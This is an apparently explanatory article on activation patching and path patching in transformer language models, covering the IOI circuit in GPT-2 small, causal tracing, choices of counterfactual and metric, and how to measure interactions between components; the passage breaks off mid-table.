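# Finding Which Components of a Neural Network Cause Its Outputs, Singly and in Combination

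## Components, interventions and dependencies between them

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. Training sets the weights that produce these numbers, but nobody writes down what any of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. One of its main tools is to run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with the values they take on another input, and see whether the output changes. Most researchers call this activation patching, or just patching, but it is also known as causal tracing or interchange intervention.

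Patching one part of a network at a time is easy, but the results are harder to interpret when the parts depend on one another. Two parts may do the same job, so removing only one changes nothing, or a part may matter only while another is active. Such cases are common in transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, partly because of how transformers are built.

### The residual stream

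A language model cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. In a transformer this vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer usually has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions: a head at one position gives weights to the earlier positions and copies over a transformed version of what it finds there. The second is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update at layer *l* as

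h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h is the residual stream at some position, a is what the attention heads add and m is what the MLP adds. After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

The residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have written. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attention layer's output is also a sum, with one term from each head. Textbooks stack the results of all the heads and multiply them by one large matrix. This is mathematically equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding the products. A head is therefore a convenient unit for experiments, because one can replace its contribution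 with another.

A component here is any part of the network that an experimenter can change on its own: an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that directions often match human concepts better than heads and neurons do. However, heads and neurons are already defined by the network's architecture, while finding directions takes an extra tool, such as a classifier.

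Because layers add to the stream and never overwrite it, every component has a route around it. Take two linear components, A followed by B. The first turns the input x into x + Ax. The second adds B times that, which gives

x + Ax + Bx + BAx

The four terms correspond to four routes: past both components, through A only, through B only, and through A and then B. Removing B still leaves x + Ax. Removing A removes both Ax and BAx, because B no longer receives A's output. So removing one component rarely stops the computation, but it changes the input of every later component that reads the same part of the stream. In a real transformer, the stream is still an exact sum, but the components are not linear, so a later head or MLP can respond to a missing input in ways this expansion does not predict.

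### Why researchers intervene

Much of the earlier work on language models relied on probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A probe's success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes three digits i, j and k and has three hidden units, which compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output equals the second unit. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, and if the digits are random and independent, that unit accounts for two thirds of the output's variance. But the first unit has no causal effect on the output, which can be shown by copying values from one run into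 another. On the input (1, 2, 3) the hidden units are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6) they are 9, 15 and 6, and the output is 15. Replacing the first unit's 3 with 9 during the first run leaves the output at 6, while replacing the second unit's 6 with 15 changes the output to 15.

Trained networks show the same mismatch. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts simple shapes in an image. In its final layers, a probe could read the count from the activations at an object's location with over 90% accuracy, yet patching in those activations from another image left the prediction unchanged. In the middle layers the probe did worse, but patching one object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the prediction from 1 to 2. The final-layer patch may have had no effect because the image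 background also carries the count by that depth, so other locations could still supply the answer. A null result from patching a single component cannot rule out this kind of redundancy.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features that matter for a probe with those that matter for the model's output. It gets these features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Deleting features that mattered for both the probe and the output flipped the model's output much more often than deleting the same number that mattered only for the probe.

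### From medical statistics to language models

The logic of these experiments comes from mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. James Robins and Sander Greenland defined "pure" direct and indirect effects in 1992, and Judea Pearl renamed them "natural" effects in 2001, as *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) recounts. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The natural indirect effect is how much the disease changes if patients don't get the drug but each takes the aspirin he or she would have taken on it. The natural direct effect is how much the disease changes if patients get the drug but take only as much aspirin as they would have without it.

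These quantities are hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. This problem does not arise with a neural network, because we can run it on the same input as many times as we like, with any activation set to any value.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used this to study gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. After "The nurse said that", "he" was about 0.14 times as likely as "she". After "The man said that", it was about 13.1 times as likely. They then ran the "nurse" prompt again with a chosen neuron set to its value from the "man" prompt, to measure Pearl's indirect effect with the neuron in the role of the aspirin. In related experiments on attention heads, changing 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect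 of changing all of them.

Meng and colleagues applied a similar method to factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL and named it causal tracing. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", and then restored one internal state at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

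Both these studies measured where an effect was strong, whereas Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain a whole behaviour from input to output. They proposed a circuit, a set of components and connections, as the mechanism, and researchers have used it as a test case ever since.

### The IOI task and its circuit

The behaviour is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". A person could solve this by finding the names, removing the one that occurs twice and answering with the other.

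The sentence above is a clean prompt, meaning that it produces the behaviour. An experiment also needs a counterfactual prompt that differs from it in the detail under study. One choice is to make Mary the giver, so that the right answer becomes "John". Wang and colleagues put three unrelated names into the same template, as in "Anna and Peter went to the store; Susan gave a drink to", where no name repeats and there is no single right answer. Patching can only trace what differs between the clean prompt and the counterfactual. Both counterfactuals, like the clean prompt, call for a name as the next word, so the components that signal "a name comes next" will mostly not show up.

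The usual measure of the behaviour is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Anything that raises or lowers both logits equally cancels out, so the measure isolates the choice between the two names but would not detect an intervention that made both implausible. Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, although that name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model, reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% on the task, presumably because beating every other word in the vocabulary is harder than beating one name.

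GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers label a head by its layer and its place in the layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. The circuit contains 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Look from the second "John" back to the first and signal the repetition |
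| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
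| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally, but raise the logit of "Mary" once the name movers are gone |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. Wang and colleagues tested the name movers' weights and found that these heads copy names in general. The name a head attended to was among its top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They could only guess at the purpose of the negative name movers, which may be to hedge against confident mistakes. They also said they skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. The circuit leaves out the MLPs, so it describes how heads interact while the MLPs run as usual.

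The circuit's heads can differ between models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found the same basic algorithm in GPT-2 medium, but with only one active negative head, which seemed to suppress the repeated name specifically.

### Two meanings of dependency

When researchers write that two components depend on each other, they may mean either of two things.

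One kind of dependency is a connection, in which one component's output changes what another computes or directly changes the model's output. The S-inhibition heads are connected to the name movers because what they write into the residual stream changes where the name movers attend. Elhage and colleagues noted that the residual stream connects every pair of layers. Multiplying the output weights of the earlier layer by the input weights of the later one gives "virtual weights", which measure how much the later layer reads of what the earlier one writes. Researchers can test a connection by changing only what passes along it.

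The other meaning is an interaction, where the effect of changing both components together differs from the sum of their separate effects. The components need not be connected. Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary model with two identical sub-circuits that run in parallel, neither reading from the other, and whose results pass through an OR operation. Disabling one sub-circuit has no effect, but disabling both destroys the behaviour. They found something similar in GPT-2 small. The model still did the IOI task well when they knocked out any single MLP after the first, but couldn't do it when they knocked out all of those MLPs at once.

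When one component feeds into another, their effects tend to interact, even when everything is linear. Suppose that A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, that B copies A, and that the output is A + B. Setting A to 0 also sets B to 0, so the output falls by 2. Setting only B to 0 lowers it by 1. Setting both to 0 lowers it by 2 rather than 3, the sum of the separate effects, because both separate measurements include the path from A through B.

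Pearl's drug example can show a dependency and an interaction together. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, the drug works only with aspirin, and aspirin alone does nothing. The patient recovers when given the drug, yet the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero. The direct effect is measured with aspirin held at its untreated level, which is none, so the drug doesn't work. The indirect effect is zero because it is measured by giving the aspirin without the drug.

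The apparent size of an interaction also depends on the measure. In GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues found that the effects of single neurons on gender bias summed to 4.0, while changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons work synergistically. But they measured the proportional change in a ratio of probabilities, and contributions that add in a logit difference multiply in a ratio. A thousand neurons that each added 0.00473 to the logit difference would have separate effects summing to about 4.7 on this measure and a joint effect of about 112, even with no interaction in logits. Averaging over many prompts complicates the comparison, so some real synergy may remain. For attention heads, the sums were within 11.3% of the joint effect. But on the sentences used for heads, the total effect in GPT-2 small was only 0.25, and for changes that small, the proportional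 change in a ratio is close to the change in its logarithm.

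## How to patch one component or connection

The basic experiment is simple, but it involves several choices that can each change which components look important. The steps below follow *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024).

1. Choose a behaviour and a number that measures it, such as the logit difference in the IOI task.
2. Write pairs of clean and counterfactual prompts. The two prompts in a pair should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.
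3. Run the model on both prompts, record the measure and save the activations. Researchers call this caching.
4. Run the model again on one of the prompts, but overwrite one component's activation with its cached value from the other.
5. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record the measure again.
6. Repeat for every component of interest and average over many pairs.

Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small therefore takes two ordinary runs and 144 patched runs per pair.

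### A worked example

The logits in this example are invented. The clean prompt is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and the counterfactual prompt makes Mary the giver.

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Counterfactual | 12.5 | 14.5 | −2.0 |
| Counterfactual, with one head set to its clean value | 13.2 | 14.2 | −1.0 |
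| Clean, with the same head set to its counterfactual value | 14.6 | 12.1 | 2.5 |

The third run is denoising, which puts a clean value into the counterfactual run. The fourth is noising, which does the reverse. To compare scores across prompts and models, researchers usually divide by the gap between the two unpatched runs, here 3.0 − (−2.0) = 5.0:

denoising effect = (patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual) = (−1.0 + 2.0) / 5.0 = 0.2

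noising effect = (clean − patched) / (clean − counterfactual) = (3.0 − 2.5) / 5.0 = 0.1

In either direction, 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it had as much effect as changing the whole prompt. A negative denoising effect means the component's clean value pushes the model away from the right answer.

A middling score can be misleading. Suppose a patch only destroyed the model's ability to choose between the two names, leaving their logits equal. The logit difference would be 0, and the denoising effect would be (0 + 2.0) / 5.0 = 0.4, twice the score of the head in the table. A counterfactual with three unrelated names avoids this problem because its logit difference is already near zero.

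Averaging scores across pairs can also mislead. Suppose that on a second pair the gap is only 0.5 and denoising the head recovers 0.4 of that 0.5, for a score of 0.8. The mean of the two scores is 0.5, but dividing the total effect by the total gap gives 1.4 / 5.5, or about 0.25. Dividing the totals is safer because a pair on which the model barely distinguishes the two prompts can't dominate the result.

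### Noising or denoising

Noising shows which activations are needed to maintain the behaviour, and denoising shows which are enough to restore it. The two can give different results for the same component, for example when another component has the same function.

When denoising a late component has a large effect, the effect may be partly due to earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to both words and raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already reflects the information the head copied.

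In their experience, denoising tends to find too little and noising too much. Prompts that differ only slightly help with both problems. If there is time for only one direction, the choice depends on the question. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score chatbots' answers, uses noising by default and suggests denoising to find components that can flip the score on their own.

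### Choosing the counterfactual

A patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of counterfactual decides what the experiment is about. For the clean prompt "Mary and John … John", whose answer is "Mary", some options are:

| Counterfactual | What differs |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The right answer and its position in the sentence |
| John and Mary … Mary | The right answer, but not its position |
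| Mary and John … Alex | Whether any name is repeated |
| Anna and Peter … Susan | All the names, and whether any is repeated |

The first two rows look almost the same but would give different results. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the signal from the S-inhibition heads is mostly about position, and it steers the name movers away from either the first or the second name in the sentence. In the second row, the repeated name is the second one, as in the clean prompt, so patching would miss most of the signal and these heads would look unimportant.

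Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, saw a similar problem in GPT-2 small. They changed the second "John" to "Mary", denoised one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. This test detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every version of the test detected all three name movers. They recommend trying several corruptions. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making small changes while exploring and using a wide range of prompts when confirming a circuit.

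When a behaviour has no natural matched prompt, one can add Gaussian noise to the vectors of the important tokens, as Meng and colleagues did. They used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token vectors. With only one standard deviation, the gap between the clean and noised runs became too small to measure the effects of single states reliably. A noised prompt also has no right answer of its own, so it doesn't supply the wrong answer needed for a logit difference.

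Noise and word swaps can locate a behaviour in different places. Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from swaps, which hardly stood out. But on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swaps gave the sharper result.

The simplest replacements for a component's activation are zero and its mean over a dataset. Both remove the detail under study, but they also remove information that the clean and counterfactual prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly better, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. *reward-lens* recommends zeroing only when no matched pair is available. If nearly every component looks essential, or the patched model stops producing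 sensible words, the replacement has probably damaged more than the behaviour under study. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) warns that different replacements can yield different circuits for the same model and task.

### Choosing the measure

The logit difference is usually the best choice, because components that raise the logits of all the names equally don't affect it. But it requires a wrong answer to compare with the right one, and some tasks have many. For "The war lasted from 1873 to 18", Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, compare the logits of two-digit endings above 73 with those of 73 and below. In a task about completing a program's documentation, they compare the right variable name with the highest-scoring wrong one.

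Probability is easier to interpret but can hide components that work against the right answer, such as head 11.10, a negative name mover in GPT-2 small. In Zhang and Nanda's counterfactual runs, the answer to the clean prompt had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Restoring 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed to count as detected. When the counterfactual prompt used three unrelated names, the probability started at 0.0005, and measuring it missed both negative name movers, which the logit difference still detected.

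A third measure, KL divergence, compares the model's probabilities for every possible next word in two runs. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. It doesn't require choosing a wrong answer, and Zhang and Nanda consider it reasonable for finding circuits. But it also detects components that only shift probability among irrelevant words, so an unexpected component is worth checking with the logit difference.

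With any of these measures, positive and negative effects can cancel in the average, so Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, usually average the absolute size of the change. They also describe a case where cancellation helps, in which the prompts ask which of two animals is bigger and the model generally prefers common words. Adding the same questions with "smaller" makes this preference help as often as it hurts, so its effect cancels in the average and the effects of the components that store facts about animals remain.

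### Choosing the unit

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large units. Patching the whole residual stream at one layer and position replaces everything the model has computed there so far, which shows roughly where the relevant information is. One can then patch the outputs of MLPs and heads, and then single neurons or learned features. Patching a learned direction requires finding the direction first.

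Patching a large unit can give a large score for trivial reasons. Restoring the last layer's residual stream at the final position always restores the answer, because the model computes its output from that vector alone. In GPT-2, patching the first MLP has a large effect whatever the task.

Patching a small unit can have too little effect to be useful. Meng and colleagues found that restoring one MLP layer had a negligible effect, so they restored a window of ten neighbouring layers at once. But a window's effect can't be divided among its layers. Zhang and Nanda compared the effects of restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers with the sums of the single-layer effects. The peak effects for the windows were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peaks of the sums, respectively. Zhang and Nanda suggest that several layers may do a calculation together, or that restoring a window may block corrupted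 information that would enter between layers if they were restored singly. They recommend trying single layers first.

### Causal tracing and its critics

Meng and colleagues' causal tracing is a denoising experiment with noise as the corruption and probability as the measure. It consists of three runs:

- **Clean run.** The model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenters cache its activations. Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0%.
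- **Noised-subject run.** They add noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", repeating this with ten samples of noise per prompt. The probability falls to 8.5%.
- **Restoration run.** They use the noised subject again but set one hidden state back to its clean value, and let the model compute everything after it.

The total effect is the clean probability minus the noised one. The indirect effect of a state is the restored probability minus the noised one, which is a denoising effect before normalisation. The layer-15 state that recovered 8.7 of 18.6 points would have a normalised score of about 0.47.

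Strong effects appeared in the last layers at the end of the prompt, where any information about the answer must eventually arrive. They also appeared in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, which was a new discovery. Restoring a window of MLPs there recovered up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

They then restored hidden states while holding the MLPs at that token at their noised values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, but states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. Freezing the attention layers instead did not produce this pattern. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs look up facts about the subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. To test this, they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the weights of a single MLP so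 that the model gives a different answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris.

Results for individual facts vary a lot around the average. In Meng and colleagues' examples, the decisive token for naming the maker of Windows Media Player is "Windows" rather than "Player", and some facts have no decisive token in the subject. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, found that many traces of single facts don't show the division between early MLPs and late attention. The division was also absent when they traced grammatical agreement.

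The choice of measure also affects the result. With swapped subjects, Zhang and Nanda found that the summed effects at the last subject token were 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that using tracing to locate where a model stores a fact barely helps predict how well an edit at a given layer will change that fact. The paper compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well ROME could replace the fact by editing that layer, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

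ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But across four editing methods and five versions of the task, tracing still explained at most 3.2% more of the variation than the choice of layer did. It explained only about 3% more even in the most favourable version, where the edit had to force the right answer after noise was added to the subject.

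Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. Tracing would then show where the model carries a fact on its way to the output, which may not be the best place to change it. If so, the success or failure of an edit doesn't confirm or refute a tracing result.

Niu and colleagues also doubt that ROME edits knowledge in any full sense. After an edit made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit changed the recommended professional for a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, but the recommendation for "tooth pain" was still a dentist. These failures concern the edits, so they are weaker evidence about tracing.

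### Path patching: testing one connection

When an experimenter patches a component, the change reaches every later component that reads from it. The score therefore covers all routes from that component to the output. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced to find the IOI circuit, changes only what passes from one component, the sender, to another, the receiver. For noising a direct connection, the steps are:

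1. Run the model on both prompts and cache the activations.
2. Take the receiver's input from the clean run, subtract the sender's clean output and add its counterfactual output. This works because the residual stream is a sum.
3. Compute the receiver's output from the edited input.
4. Run the clean prompt again with the receiver fixed at that output, let later components respond, and record the measure.

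The sender's own output stays clean for every other component. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, that computes

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

Let x′ be the counterfactual input. Patching the whole of f₀ gives

f₁(f₀(x′) + x) + f₀(x′) + x

while patching only the connection from f₀ to f₁ gives

f₁(f₀(x′) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times in G, once for each route through the network. Setting any of these occurrences to x′ tests the corresponding routes.

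When the receiver is an attention head, an experimenter can patch its query, key and value inputs separately. The match between the query at the head's own position and the keys at earlier positions determines where the head attends, and the head then copies values from those positions. For example, if an S-inhibition head changes where a name mover attends, it must do so through the name mover's queries or keys.

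Path patching can distinguish cases that patching whole components cannot. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two such cases. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B takes A's output as input and amplifies or weakens the signal. Patching A changes the output in both cases, but patching the direct connection from A to the output changes it only in the second.

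Noising and denoising also need different numbers of connections. In the "Nobel Peace" example, denoising the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough, because the head then passes on the right information by itself. In a noising test that corrupts everything else, the connection from the head to the neuron must stay clean too, so only noising requires the full circuit.

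Researchers find a circuit by working backwards from the logits. They first treat the logits as the receiver and test every head as a sender. The heads with large effects become the next receivers, and earlier heads become the next senders. This avoids testing every connection. GPT-2 small has 9,504 connections between heads in different layers, or three times as many if queries, keys and values are counted separately. The search is still slow in large models. Andersen and colleagues first discarded heads that seemed irrelevant to the task, which removed 56% of the search space on average and reduced the computation needed for path patching by 60% to 93%. Other shortcuts estimate the effects from gradients.

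The method can also show that an explanation is incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text, in a small model with two layers of attention and no MLPs. In the standard account, an induction head uses a previous-token head to find what followed the current word last time, and reads everything else directly from the token vectors. The researchers kept those routes intact and fed unrelated text through the others. On a scale where 0% is no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter, the standard account scored 28.2%. Adding routes through first-layer heads at the relevant tokens, and dropping some that seemed unnecessary, raised the score to 48.6%.

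A circuit made of connections also needs to be tested at the level of connections. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied circuits for copying sequences in five models and found that keeping these extra connections raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Activations outside the normal range

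A patched value usually comes from a real prompt, but the model may never produce it together with the other activations in the run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a model's activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. With enough patches, this must happen for any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also found that three common interventions moved real models' activations away from their natural distribution.

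Zhang and Nanda saw signs of a related problem when they added noise to IOI prompts. On clean prompts, 58% of the name movers' attention went to the right name. Replacing one name with another kept this pattern but exchanged the names' roles. Under noise, the attention was split 26% to 21% between the two names. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04), but only about half of it (0.49) after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it fits the view that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information.

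An abnormal activation can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units that assigns an input to class A if any of them is active. The third unit is never active on natural inputs from either class. They added the average difference between the classes' activations to the activations for a class-B input, whose natural score is 0. The score rose to 0.5 and the answer changed to A, but only because the third unit had become active. When they moved the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations, the third unit became inactive and the patch no longer changed the answer.

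Such a side effect can also stay hidden. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produced class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, although the network would not have produced C in those contexts without the patch.

If a patched activation is abnormal only in directions that the following weights map to zero, the abnormality can't affect the output, though it may still matter for a claim about how the individual weights work. Grant and colleagues recommend measuring how much patched activations differ from natural ones and repeating the patch in different contexts.

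They also tried a remedy for interventions on learned directions. While learning the directions, they penalised patched activations that were far from natural examples with the same intended content. On artificial data, this cut the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. A light penalty also reduced the distance in a language model with seven billion parameters, again without reducing accuracy. But unusual pathways may still be active even when the distance is smaller, and they have no general way to tell harmful deviations from harmless ones.

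## How pairs and larger groups of components interact

To detect an interaction, an experimenter patches each component singly, then patches them together in the same run, and compares the results.

### Pairs

Let e(A) be the effect of patching component A alone and e(A, B) the joint effect of patching A and B in the same run. The interaction of the pair is the joint effect minus the two single effects:

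I(A, B) = e(A, B) − e(A) − e(B)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, 2.5 after noising A, 2.6 after noising B and 1.4 after noising both. The single effects are 0.5 and 0.4, the joint effect is 1.6, and the interaction is 0.7.

The interaction is also the change in one component's effect when the other already has its patched value. Noising B lowers the logit difference by 0.4 in an otherwise clean run, but by 2.5 − 1.4 = 1.1 when A is at its counterfactual value. The interaction is again 0.7, and starting with B instead of A gives the same number. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) interpret a positive interaction under noising to mean that each component matters more once the other is gone, and a negative one to mean that it matters less.

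The interaction is zero whenever the output is a function of A plus a function of B, even if both functions are highly nonlinear. If the output is instead A × B, the noising interaction is minus the product of the changes in A and B. Halving both changes halves the single effects but divides the interaction by four, so an interaction can be hard to detect when the counterfactual prompt is very close to the clean one.

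### AND, OR and addition

In the simplest examples, only two components affect the output, and both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. An AND outputs 1 only if both components are 1, and an OR outputs 1 if at least one is.

| Output | Direction | Effect of A | Effect of B | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | Noising | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A OR B | Noising | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
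| A + B | Noising | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A AND B | Denoising | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A OR B | Denoising | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A + B | Denoising | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that noising single components misses ORs and denoising them misses ANDs. Noising either input of an AND breaks it, so noising detects both inputs. But when one input of an OR is noised, the other still produces the output, so both look irrelevant. Denoising either input restores an OR, but restoring an AND requires denoising both.

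Philosophers of causation call the OR problem overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it.

A search that removes components as it goes may find only one of the two components in an OR, A and B. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The search noises A, sees no change, and leaves A at its counterfactual value. When it then noises B, the output collapses, so it keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead, so two runs of the same search can return different circuits when they test components in different orders.

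Perfect ORs may be rare. Mueller pointed out in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, which leaves each with some measurable effect. But a partial OR is easy to produce. If A and B each add 1 to an output that can't rise above 1.5, noising either component lowers the output by 0.5 and noising both lowers it by 1.5, for an interaction of +0.5. A researcher who keeps only components with an effect above 0.6 would discard both.

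It helps to test each component with both noising and denoising, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend, as does Mueller. In the table, A's noising effect minus its denoising effect is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for addition. Chen and colleagues use this difference to sort connections into the three types automatically. In a full network, according to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, it gives the component's interaction with everything that bypasses it. A large difference therefore suggests that the component interacts with something, but further patching is needed to identify what.

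A negative interaction under noising does not establish an AND, because a chain of components can produce one too. Suppose that B copies A and the output equals B. Noising A, B or both lowers the output by 1, so the interaction is −1, as for an AND. Denoising distinguishes the two cases. In the chain, restoring A also restores B, so both single effects are 1 and the interaction is again −1. An AND would give single effects of 0 and an interaction of +1.

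### Three or more components

For three components, the interaction is the part of the joint effect that the single effects and pairwise interactions don't account for. Written in terms of measured effects, it is

I(A, B, C) = e(A, B, C) − e(A, B) − e(A, C) − e(B, C) + e(A) + e(B) + e(C)

The general rule for a set S, known as the inclusion-exclusion or Möbius formula, is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) e(T), summed over all subsets T of S

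where |S| is the number of components in S, and patching nothing has an effect of 0. The number of components in S is the order of the interaction. For a single component, I(A) is just e(A). Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, apply this formula to the effects of removing attention heads, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply it to noising.

The interactions of all orders add up exactly to the joint effect:

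e(S) = Σ I(T), summed over all non-empty subsets T of S

We can see why by substituting the formula for each I(T) and counting how often the effect of a smaller set R appears. It appears once for every set that contains R and is contained in S. If S has k components that R lacks, there are "k choose j" ways to add j of them, each with the sign (−1)^j, so the total is (1 − 1)^k = 0 and only e(S) remains. This holds for any model and any measure, so it is not evidence about how a network works, but an experiment can show which terms are large.

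The next table gives the noising results for four outputs computed from three components. Each component is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. The majority output is 1 if at least two of the three components are 1.

| Output | Each single effect | Joint effect of each pair | Joint effect of all three | Each pairwise interaction | Third-order interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
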